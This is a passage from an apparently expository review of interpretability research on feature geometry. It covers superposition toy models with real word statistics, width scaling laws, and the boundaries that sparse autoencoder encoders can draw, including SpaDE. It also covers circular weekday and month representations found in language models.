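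Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial correlations with those of real text. After removing common function words, they took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and treated each word as a ground-truth feature. Each input is a "bag of words", a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which words occur in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the 2022 autoencoder on about 1.6 million such lists.

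The output for word $i$ is

$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \underbrace{\sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big).$$

When words are correlated, interference from other words can be evidence that word $i$ is present. If the words were independent, the interference would carry no information about this, and the network could only try to keep it small or filter it out. Suppose two words always occur together and share one dimension, each with direction 0.71. When both are present, each output gets 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

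The same thing happens with any number of words if their correlations are strong enough. Suppose that all the inputs lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace. The network can then choose $W$ so that $P = W^\top W$ projects onto that subspace, which leaves every input unchanged: $Px = x$. Writing this out for word $i$ gives

$$\sum_{j \ne i} P_{ij}\, x_j = (1 - P_{ii})\, x_i,$$

so the interference is proportional to the word's own value and vanishes when the word is absent. Real text fits this condition only roughly. Some harmful interference remains, and the ReLU and a negative bias still have to remove it.

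A network with a ReLU could instead ignore the correlations and store words in nearly independent directions. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, discourages this. Storing words this way needs a direction of length about 1 for each of the $d$ features, so the squared weights add up to about $d$. For a projection onto $m$ dimensions, they add up to exactly $m$. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the first sum is about ten times the second. The comparison is fair only if both solutions reconstruct the data about equally well, which depends on how nearly the data fit in $m$ dimensions. A network can also reduce the sum of its squared weights by dropping features altogether.

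Their experiments fit the argument fairly well. One small test used 12 artificial "months" whose correlations ran in a cycle. Below six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as PCA would. From six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with 12 dimensions it gave each month its own perpendicular direction. On Wikipedia text, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 but became clear again when the researchers added weight decay.

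The months of the year also formed a circle in the directions learned by a network with 1,000 dimensions. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and PCA on the raw month data already gives a circle. Seasonal words lay near their months, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". If a passage mentioned all 12 months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled out. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the months ($R^2 = 0.98$), although none of their directions were perpendicular. With two antipodal features, it could have reached an $R^2$ of only 0.5.

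The network can use both mechanisms for the same word. It reconstructed "Beatles" with an $R^2$ above 0.5 on ordinary passages, but almost not at all when it was the only word in the input. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. In similar passages without it, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered 522 of the most frequent words at an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, while another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder.

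Even words that the network stored inaccurately, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, fell into meaningful clusters, because the network had placed them according to which words they occur with. So a neat cluster of directions in a real model doesn't by itself show that the model stores those concepts accurately. Separately, the same correlations between words cause SAEs to learn wrong directions.

### Which geometry appears in language models

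Researchers had already found clusters of related concepts and ordered circles of months and weekdays in language models. The original toy model with independent features predicts neither. It predicts small overlaps or opposite directions, with neighbours unrelated in meaning. Elhage and colleagues' tests with correlated features produced side-by-side pairs, a step towards clusters, but nothing resembling an ordered circle. The bag-of-words version produces both clusters and circles, though it is still a very simple model and reconstructs words instead of predicting the next one. Prieto and colleagues also found both in a two-layer transformer trained on the same articles, but its task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is close to the original task.

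Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about language models in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They studied word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, the table of co-occurrences has a cyclic symmetry, and its main components are sine and cosine waves over the year. Plotting one against the other gives a circle. They derived the whole curve, including smaller ripples at higher frequencies, and it closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

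They also removed every sentence that named more than one month, and the circle remained in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the time of year, because the months' relations to those words are enough to fix the order. This supports the idea that the circle comes from the statistics of text, but means that correlations among the months themselves are not essential.

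Circles can also form without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, using data in which no number was correlated with any other, and its representations of the numbers still formed circles. This network represents sines and cosines because it calculates with them. Keeping only the directions that encode these values reduced accuracy from 100% to 94%, while removing only those directions reduced it to 3%. A circle in a language model might therefore reflect the text, a computation, or both, and we can't tell which from its shape alone. These results also don't show whether an SAE can recover such a circle as one concept.

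### A prediction about model width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to derive a numerical prediction for how fast the loss falls as a model's width $m$, the number of dimensions of its activations, increases. They then tested the prediction on language models.

If many more than $m$ unit vectors share $m$ dimensions, their squared dot products must average at least about $1/m$. The toy model's error from interference is proportional to these squared dot products, so it should fall as $1/m$ if the network stores all the features and keeps the average near this limit. Liu and colleagues trained toys with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, using three quite different frequency distributions. They fitted the loss as $1/m^{\alpha}$ and found $\alpha$ values of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. To get these results, they changed the training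 rule to push every feature vector towards length 1. With ordinary weight decay, the toys stored only the most frequent features, and the loss depended on how common the dropped ones were.

They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix that turns an activation into a score for every token. All the tokens had directions of non-zero length, so these matrices do store more features than dimensions. The mean squared overlaps roughly followed $1/m$, but the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line. For the loss on four text datasets, they fitted

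$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

with a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and dataset. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

These values are close to 1, which is impressive for such a simple toy model, but they don't show that interference causes the trend. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so Liu and colleagues had to argue that the loss due to limited depth behaves similarly. They also cite other theories that predict a $1/m$ law for different reasons, such as noise averaging out over many parameters. Shi and colleagues caution that the match concerns the language-model head and does not identify the mechanism. A follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), separates width from depth in the Pythia models and again finds that the loss falls in inverse proportion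 to width, but notes that the range of model sizes is too small for the result to be very conclusive.

Even in the toy model, the prediction holds only over a limited range. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the model with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average, and without the rule that pushes directions towards length 1. The $1/m$ law appeared only above a critical width. Below it, the network stored some features and gave the others directions of almost zero length, although all the features were statistically identical. No method could recover these dropped features from the activations. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, and it is larger if some features are rarer than others. Nobody knows whether real models are above or below the critical width for concepts other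 than tokens.

The successful prediction depends only on the average size of the overlaps, so it is not evidence for the pentagon arrangement. A toy model can predict that average correctly even if it gets the detailed arrangement wrong.

### A result with an unintended cause

Researchers can also misunderstand how a toy model works. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a "compressed computation" toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions of sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have a loss of 0.083 per feature, and the trained network's loss was lower. This looked like computation in superposition, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons, rather than only storing more features than it has dimensions.

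Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The toy gave its 100 inputs fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and carried them past the neurons to the output. These directions overlapped slightly, so each output also received small amounts of the other inputs. The neurons had to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the set-up is equivalent to training the neurons on the target

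$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes other inputs into each label. The advantage grew with the size of $M$, up to a limit, and on sparse inputs it disappeared when they set $M$ to zero. A network trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. The neurons had mostly learned the 50 strongest directions of the mixing matrix.

This removes one apparent example of computation in superposition but doesn't show that such computation is impossible. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found that 1,000 neurons in a different toy model could learn to approximate the logical AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 sparse inputs, with every neuron contributing to every output.

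## Whether a boundary can separate one concept from the others

An SAE latent fires on a region of activation space. For activation recovery, that region must contain the activations with the concept and exclude all others. Whether a latent can do this depends on the shape of the boundary that the SAE's encoder can produce, so a concept's direction alone doesn't determine whether an SAE can detect it.

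*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) defines a concept as a set of activations instead of a direction. It argues that people already interpret latents this way, by collecting the inputs on which a latent fires and looking for what those inputs have in common.

The two definitions agree if a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others. The activations that contain the concept are then those with a positive projection onto its direction, so a flat boundary separates them from the rest. If directions overlap, such a boundary may not exist. The earlier activation (2.6, 0.8) is ambiguous between December and French, so no boundary of any shape can put it on the right side in both cases. A concept can also occupy its own region without having its own direction, for example if a model encodes several concepts as different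 distances along one ray.

### Flat boundaries, angles and distances

A concept is *linearly* separable if a flat boundary can divide its activations from all others. It is *angularly* separable if an activation's direction from a fixed centre, usually the origin, is enough to tell whether the concept is present. A region defined by angle is a cone, so when the centre is the origin, a region that contains $x$ also contains every positive multiple of $x$. A concept is separable *by distance* if its activations lie closer to its own reference point than to those of other concepts, and a region defined this way can be closed on all sides.

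Suppose five equally common concepts form tight clusters at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 along one ray from the origin. A flat boundary can separate the outermost cluster from the rest. But whichever side of a flat boundary contains the third cluster also contains the first two or the last two. That side therefore contains at least three clusters, and a latent that is active on exactly three has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5 for the third concept.

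Angle cannot separate the five clusters because they have the same direction. A detector based on angle fires on all of them, with a precision of 1/5 and an F1 of 0.33. Distance to a reference point on each cluster separates all five.

### The encoder as a projection

Hindupur and colleagues derive the boundary that each SAE design can draw from the last step of its encoder. They show that the usual nonlinearities take the vector of pre-activations $v$ and return the nearest point in some allowed set $S$:

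$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|_2^2$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors in $S$ must also have at most $k$ non-zero entries. In the earlier example with three latents, TopK moved the pre-activations (2.6, 2.2, 0.8) to (2.6, 2.2, 0), the nearest vector with two non-zero entries. Hindupur and colleagues write JumpReLU, which is not a single projection, as a shifted ReLU plus a step function that projects onto vectors of zeros and ones.

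Training an SAE is therefore sparse coding with an extra restriction: the code must be the projection of a linear function of the activation. This restriction fixes the shape of each latent's receptive field, the region where it is active:

$$\mathcal{F}_j = \{x : z_j(x) > 0\}$$

A ReLU latent fires in the half-space where $w_j \cdot x + b_j > 0$. A JumpReLU latent also fires in a half-space, but with a different threshold. A TopK latent fires where fewer than $k$ other latents have a larger pre-activation. Without encoder biases, each comparison $w_j \cdot x \ge w_q \cdot x$ has a flat boundary through the origin. For a given set of top $k$ latents, these boundaries enclose a hyperpyramid, a flat-sided region that widens without end from a corner at the origin. The receptive field of a latent is the union of the hyperpyramids for all the top-$k$ sets that include it. Implementations usually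 subtract a learned bias from the activation first, which moves the corner to that bias.

A single ReLU or JumpReLU latent can therefore isolate a concept only if the concept is linearly separable, while a TopK latent needs one that is separable by angle. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that every SAE embodies an assumption about how concepts are organised, even if its designers never stated one. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, propose making such assumptions explicit by specifying a class of probability distributions for the concepts and then proving whether the activations determine the concepts. The projection argument is weaker than such a proof, because it shows that a latent can't isolate concepts of the wrong shape but doesn't guarantee that training will find those of the right shape.

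### Six clusters in two dimensions

Hindupur and colleagues tested the argument on six round clusters in a plane, each representing one concept. The cluster centres were spaced 60° apart around the origin, alternately 1 and 3 units from it, and each cluster had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

A linear boundary can separate each outer cluster from the other five, but it can't separate an inner cluster, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, whose sides pass 1.5 units from the origin. Any half-space that contains an inner cluster must therefore contain at least one outer cluster. Angle separates all six almost perfectly, because the edge of each inner cluster's 60° sector is more than three standard deviations from the cluster's centre.

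They trained SAEs with 128 latents at a range of sparsity levels and recorded the F1 scores of the five best latents for one outer and one inner cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on the outer cluster but never more than about 0.5 on the inner one. A half-space that directly faces the inner cluster also scores about 0.5, because it includes the two outer neighbours. Tilting it by 30° excludes one neighbour and raises the score to about 0.67. The SAEs' 0.5 is therefore due partly to training and partly to the limits of a half-space.

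TopK scored moderately on both clusters, which is worse than the theory allows. Hindupur and colleagues list TopK as compatible with concepts that an angle can separate, even if no flat boundary can, and these clusters meet that condition. They suggest that the score reflects variation among latents, since the single best one captured the outer cluster quite well. The choice of $k$ may also have mattered, because they ran TopK only with $k$ between 4 and 64. It could therefore use at least four latents on every point, although each point contained one concept and had only two coordinates. With large $k$, TopK learned to use two latents as coordinate axes for all the data, which reconstructs every point without isolating any concept.

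The fourth SAE in the test was SpaDE, the paper's own design, which reached an F1 score of 1 on both clusters. Its reconstruction error was similar to that of ReLU and JumpReLU, so reconstruction error again did not reflect the difference in F1.

### How SpaDE works

SpaDE stands for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, which is a point in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance $d_i = \|x - w_i\|_2^2$ from the activation to every prototype and multiplies it by $-\lambda$, so that the nearest prototype gets the highest score. It then applies sparsemax, which projects the scores onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1:

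$$z = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d)$$

Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every pre-activation and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the remaining values add up to 1. For example, it turns (2.6, 2.2, 0.8) into (0.7, 0.3, 0). The number of non-zero values can vary from one input to the next.

With only two prototypes, the first latent's value is

$$z_1 = \tfrac12\big(1 + \lambda(d_2 - d_1)\big),$$

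cut off at 0 and 1, and the second latent gets the rest. Let the prototypes be at 1 and 3 on a line, with $\lambda = 0.5$. For an activation at 1.6, the squared distances are 0.36 and 1.96, which gives values of 0.9 and 0.1. For an activation at 1.2, they are 0.04 and 3.24. The formula then exceeds 1, so the first latent gets the value 1 and the second is inactive. Both latents fire only between 1.5 and 2.5, and doubling $\lambda$ halves the width of this zone. SpaDE learns $\lambda$ during training.

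SpaDE can isolate an inner cluster when prototypes on every side close off a latent's receptive field. Its sparsity penalty, $\sum_i z_i d_i$, also pulls each prototype towards the activations on which its latent fires.

The distances are less exotic than they look. Expanding the square gives

$$-\lambda d_i = 2\lambda\, w_i \cdot x - \lambda\|w_i\|^2 - \lambda\|x\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every latent, so it doesn't affect sparsemax's output. The other terms form an ordinary linear encoder with a bias that lowers the scores of prototypes far from the origin. SpaDE can isolate the inner clusters because it combines this bias with competition between latents. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and freely chosen encoder biases could produce the same nearest-prototype boundaries, so the experiment doesn't show that an SAE needs to compute distances.

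The bias does matter, though. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) describes an SAE that applies sparsemax to similarity scores between the activation and each concept vector. If these scores are dot products without a bias, a latent that fires at some point on a ray also fires at every point closer to the origin. Such a latent could not isolate the third of the five clusters in the earlier example.

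### How much the cluster test shows

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle concepts that flat boundaries can't separate, then built a dataset with such concepts. This is a fair way to demonstrate a mechanism, but it is weak evidence that SpaDE is the better SAE in general, which they don't claim. SpaDE also had a different sparsity penalty from the other SAEs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary. SpaDE sometimes divided a cluster more finely than the experimenters had, which they list as a risk when the code is too sparse.

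A more serious limitation is that each activation belongs to only one cluster and so contains exactly one concept. The data have six concepts in two dimensions but no sums of concepts, so they contain no superposition in the sense that motivated SAEs. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and expect their argument about assumptions to hold despite it.

A method based on distance can miss a concept when the activation is a sum of several. Suppose SpaDE has one prototype at (2, 0), where "is a verb" occurs alone with strength 2, and another at (0.6, 0.8), where "mentions December" occurs alone with strength 1. When both occur together, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). Its squared distances to the prototypes are 1 and 4, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ only the verb latent fires, although "mentions December" is present at its usual strength. A smaller $\lambda$ would make both fire, but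 it would also make latents less exclusive everywhere else. SpaDE could also learn a prototype for the combination, but ten concepts that combine freely have 1,023 possible combinations.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SpaDE on concepts that occur together. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, ran them through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how well the best latent for each concept correlated with its label. TopK and an SAE trained on differences between pairs of activations were among the best unsupervised methods. SpaDE was not among them, although its scores stayed steady until the correlation between two concepts exceeded 0.5. Ekdeep Singh Lubana worked on both this paper and the one that introduced SpaDE, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the result.

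Surrounded concepts may also be less common in real models than in the toy. Three clusters are enough to surround a fourth in a plane, but in 512 dimensions it takes at least 513, unless the clusters lie in a common subspace with fewer dimensions. Surrounded concepts in real models would therefore usually need some special structure. Hindupur and colleagues cite several candidates from earlier work, including "onion" features, in which information depends on a vector's magnitude, much like the five clusters on a ray. The circle of weekdays, which they also cite, is a poor example because a straight line can cut any one point off a circle, so each weekday is linearly separable if its cluster is tight enough.

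### Combining several latents

A concept that no single latent isolates may still be easy to read from several latents together. Zhang and colleagues analyse groups of latents and count a group as active only where all its members fire. For ReLU latents, the region where a group is active is an intersection of half-spaces, which can be closed on all sides.

Their conditions use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a given set of points. Let $A$ be a finite set of activations with the concept and $B$ a finite set without it. Some ReLU latent can separate them if and only if

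$$\text{Conv}(A) \cap \text{Conv}(B) = \varnothing,$$

whereas a group of latents needs only

$$\text{Conv}(A) \cap B = \varnothing.$$

So the other activations may surround the concept, as long as none lies inside its hull. The six clusters satisfy this condition. A half-space tilted 30° to one side contains the inner cluster and one outer neighbour, and one tilted 30° the other way contains the inner cluster and the other neighbour. Their overlap contains almost nothing but the inner cluster. A ReLU SAE can therefore represent the concept in its code even if no single latent scores well. About 1,400 latents are also enough to form a million different pairs, though how many of those pairs are useful depends on the geometry.

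Zhang and colleagues checked whether trained SAEs contain such groups. They again used two-dimensional clusters, with eight separate clusters in one dataset and twelve partly overlapping clusters in another. On the overlapping data, they also tested the latents on points from the empty space between clusters, so a group had to fit its concept tightly to score well. The table shows the best F1 scores.

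| Concept | SAE | One latent | Group of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.41 | 0.85 (4 latents) |
| Surrounded by others | TopK | 0.46 | 0.96 (3 latents) |
| Overlaps one other | ReLU | 0.71 | 0.93 (4 latents) |
| Overlaps one other | TopK | 0.78 | 0.91 (5 latents) |
| Overlaps three others | ReLU | 0.28 | 0.63 (5 latents) |

For an easy concept at the edge of the separate clusters, a single latent of either kind scored 1. Groups of latents helped greatly with the surrounded concept but couldn't overcome heavy overlap. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best of ten training runs, and scores varied considerably between runs.

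Some of the remaining error was due to training, which didn't find the best boundaries. On the overlapping clusters, boundaries that the researchers constructed directly had an average error of 0.014, compared with 0.024 for the best trained ReLU SAE.

A close fit also takes more latents as the number of dimensions grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that groups of ReLU latents can fit a concept's region as closely as we like only if the region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. For a smooth convex region in $r$ dimensions, they bound the error of the best group of $m$ latents by a multiple of $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Halving this bound takes about 2.8 times as many latents in four dimensions and about 180 times as many in 16. In their experiments in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, the error fell more slowly in higher dimensions, as expected. TopK groups don't follow the same rule exactly, because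 a latent with a positive pre-activation may still not be among the top $k$. This can remove correct detections as well as false ones.

For all the group results, Zhang and colleagues used the labels to choose the groups, ranking latents by their F1 for the target concept and combining the top few. Somebody who doesn't know the concepts in advance can't rank latents this way, and even with only 64 latents there are 4.4 billion possible groups of eight. A good group therefore shows that the code retains the information, as a successful probe would, but it doesn't give the SAE's user a list of concepts.

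### Separability in real activations

Zhang and colleagues also measured how separable the ten labelled classes of photographs in Imagenette are in the activations of a real vision model, DINOv3. Hindupur and colleagues had used the same classes with an earlier version of the model. For each class, Zhang and colleagues fitted a support vector machine, a classifier trained to find the flat boundary with the widest margin between that class and the other nine. If it makes no errors on the data it was fitted to, the convex hull of the class doesn't intersect the convex hull of the other nine combined.

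The classes were very nearly linearly separable. The linear classifier's F1 was about 0.998, and for tench, a kind of fish, it misclassified only about one activation in 100,000. The best groups of SAE latents reached an F1 of only 0.90 for TopK and 0.75 for ReLU. The classifier was trained on the labels, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of the SAEs alone. But the half-space shape can't be the main reason for the ReLU SAE's low score, because a half-space could separate each class from the others almost perfectly. Training on reconstruction and sparsity had not produced a latent that used that half-space.

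This makes SpaDE's results on real networks harder to interpret. Hindupur and colleagues found that SpaDE also had the most class-specific latents in their grammar and image experiments, and they took the uneven scores of ReLU and JumpReLU as a sign that some classes are less linearly separable than others. A low F1 for single latents can't establish that. Fitting a linear probe to the same activations would be a better test. If the probe succeeds, the SAE could have drawn the boundary but didn't. If it fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds, the shape of the boundary more likely explains the low score.

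Sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled by star rating, were harder to separate. The selected latents had an error of about 0.17, compared with 0.04 for ReLU and 0.02 for TopK on the photographs. But each sentence had the same rating as its whole review, so a remark about parking could be labelled with any number of stars. Classes labelled this way will overlap however the model represents sentiment, so no SAE can separate them.

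## Concepts that need more than one dimension

The SAEs described so far are meant to represent each concept with one latent, which has one direction. This suits a concept such as "is a verb", whose strength is a single number. It suits the day of the week less well, because the days repeat in a cycle, and no order along a straight line puts every day next to both its neighbours. A model could instead arrange the days in a circle.

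The intrinsic dimension of a concept is the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. A point on a circle can only move forwards or backwards, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. But because the circle bends, the smallest flat subspace that contains it is a plane, which has dimension 2. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this second number the embedding dimension. The two numbers are equal when activations fill a flat subspace, but differ for most curved shapes, which the literature calls manifolds.

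Separate one-dimensional concepts can also fill a plane together. If a model stores a city's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another, the activations for cities spread over two dimensions, but the directions can be treated separately without losing anything. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) propose a statistical test for whether a concept can be split up in this way. A concept is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because, however we rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values. Real activations rarely meet these definitions exactly, so the test measures how close a concept comes to being reducible.

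### Two ways to encode the days

Suppose the seven days are unit vectors in a plane, 51.4° apart, with Monday at 0°. Two coordinates would describe every point, but some would be negative. An SAE's latents are never negative, so two of them can reach only the wedge between their directions. Three latents at 0°, 120° and 240° can together reach the whole plane. Tuesday, for example, is 1.07 times the first direction plus 0.90 times the second. No latent in this dictionary stands for a day, so we have to read the values together to tell which day it is.

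The alternative is to cover the circle piece by piece, with seven latents that each point at one day. Neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.62, so with a threshold of 0.8 exactly one latent fires for each day. Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly, but Tuesday has an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of 1.98 in the first dictionary, while both are 1 in the piecewise one. Sparsity therefore favours the piecewise solution if the dictionary has enough latents for it.

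Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this for the L1 penalty. They consider a concept whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere, and a dictionary with one latent for each perpendicular axis. If the penalty isn't too large, adding any other direction in the same subspace lowers the loss, even though the axes can already reconstruct every activation. The proof assumes that every input gets its best possible code, and it doesn't cover TopK.

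Whether extra latents help depends on whether the circle has gaps. If it consists of seven separate points, an eighth latent is useless. If the activations fill the circle evenly, extra latents keep reducing the error. With one latent firing at a time, seven latents leave an average squared error of about 6.5%, and 14 leave 1.7%. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle without gaps and found that SAEs do lower their loss by dividing it more finely. They worry that common manifolds could use up latents that would otherwise represent rare concepts. In their simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts when the most frequent concept was a manifold and the others were single directions.

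That outcome requires the gains from finer pieces to shrink more slowly than the gains from adding rarer concepts. It may not happen in practice. When the toy activations also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the manifold, and their loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real models resemble.

### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues used piecewise covering to search for multi-dimensional concepts. They clustered SAE latents by cosine similarity, because latents that cover neighbouring parts of a manifold have similar directions. They then reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B they found days and months. The activations in these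 clusters also varied in intensity, the kind of variation that stopped the toy SAEs from tiling, and this made the overall shape more like a cone.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems. In Mistral and Llama, they moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. So the plane of the circle contains nearly all the information about the day that these two models need for the task.

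Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional concepts that they could interpret. They don't know whether their method missed some, whether most need more than two dimensions, or whether few exist.

It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is a continuous ring or just seven points. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, which suggests that positions between the days encode the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found little support for it. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less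 than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

The researchers found nothing else in the gaps between days either. When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation moved inwards from one of the days towards the centre. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the days at first looked widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shift left seven separate clusters.

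Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so colours or temperatures may well behave differently. For weekdays, their results change what we should expect an SAE to find. If the model has seven states that happen to lie on a circle, an SAE with one latent per day has recovered those states correctly and misses only their arrangement.

### Clusters of unequal dimension

Concepts can also differ in how many dimensions they need. Hindupur and colleagues built five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each filling a subspace of 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. The clusters had similar total variance, and each was spread equally in every direction of its subspace. The researchers trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE SAEs at a range of sparsity levels and measured each cluster's reconstruction error as a share of its variance.

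TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, this happened at $k = 8$. A $k$ large enough for the biggest cluster therefore uses far too many latents on the smallest. The other three SAEs used more latents on the larger clusters and kept their error below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings. At one setting, SpaDE used almost exactly as many latents on each cluster as the cluster had dimensions.

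A TopK SAE could in principle represent such a cluster with $k$ smaller than the cluster's dimension. The coordinates of a point in the cluster are independent normal variables, and the largest third of them typically account for about 80% of its squared length. For a cluster on its own, a dictionary with two opposite latents per axis could therefore reach an error of 20% with $k$ at about a third of the dimension. The trained SAEs did not learn this solution and needed $k$ to exceed the dimension.

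These clusters are also reducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues, because their coordinates are independent. A 30-dimensional cluster could equally be 30 one-dimensional concepts that always occur together. The experiment therefore tests whether an SAE can vary the number of latents it uses, but provides no evidence about curved concepts.

The same problem appeared in the small transformers that Hindupur and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar. Different parts of speech occupied different numbers of dimensions, and TopK needed a different $k$ for each to bring its error below 5%. A fixed $k$ should do less harm in a large language model, where each activation presumably contains many concepts at once, and those with few dimensions leave latents free for the others. BatchTopK, which the experiment did not include, should avoid much of the problem because it fixes only the average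 number of active latents.

### Sums of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues combine curved concepts with superposition. They model an activation as a sum of points on manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds present in the input, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, such as Tuesday on the weekday circle, and $f_i$ places that position in activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They use the model to define what success would look like, and don't claim that networks follow it exactly.

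An SAE *captures* a manifold if a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, reproduces every point on it. Their subspace-recovery theorem gives conditions under which this happens for a manifold with embedding dimension $k$:

- The dictionary contains $k$ latents whose directions span exactly the manifold's subspace.
- No two directions in the dictionary are too similar. Their cosine similarity must stay below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a circle.
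- The SAE reconstructs the manifold accurately.

Then an idealised decoder that picks latents from this dictionary one at a time captures the manifold with an error proportional to the SAE's error.

These conditions are hard to meet. The seven-latent weekday dictionary breaks the second one, because neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.62. So does a published SAE for Mistral 7B, in which Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of latents linked by similarities of at least 0.5. The idealised decoder can also use negative values, which an SAE can't. And the theorem assumes the right latents are given, so it provides no reason to expect training to produce them.

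An SAE that doesn't capture a manifold may tile it with latents in one of two ways. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region and the latents rarely fire together, as in the seven-latent dictionary. In *dilution*, several redundant latents fire at every point, and the set of active latents changes gradually along the manifold, so no small group accounts for the whole manifold. Reconstruction can be excellent in both cases. Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the real obstacle to interpretation, because the latents aren't organised in any clear way.

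To tell these regimes apart without knowing the manifolds, the paper fits an Ising model from physics to a record of which latents are active for each input. The model estimates a coupling for every pair of latents. The coupling is positive if the two fire together more often than their firing rates and the other latents would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Within a group, couplings are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution.

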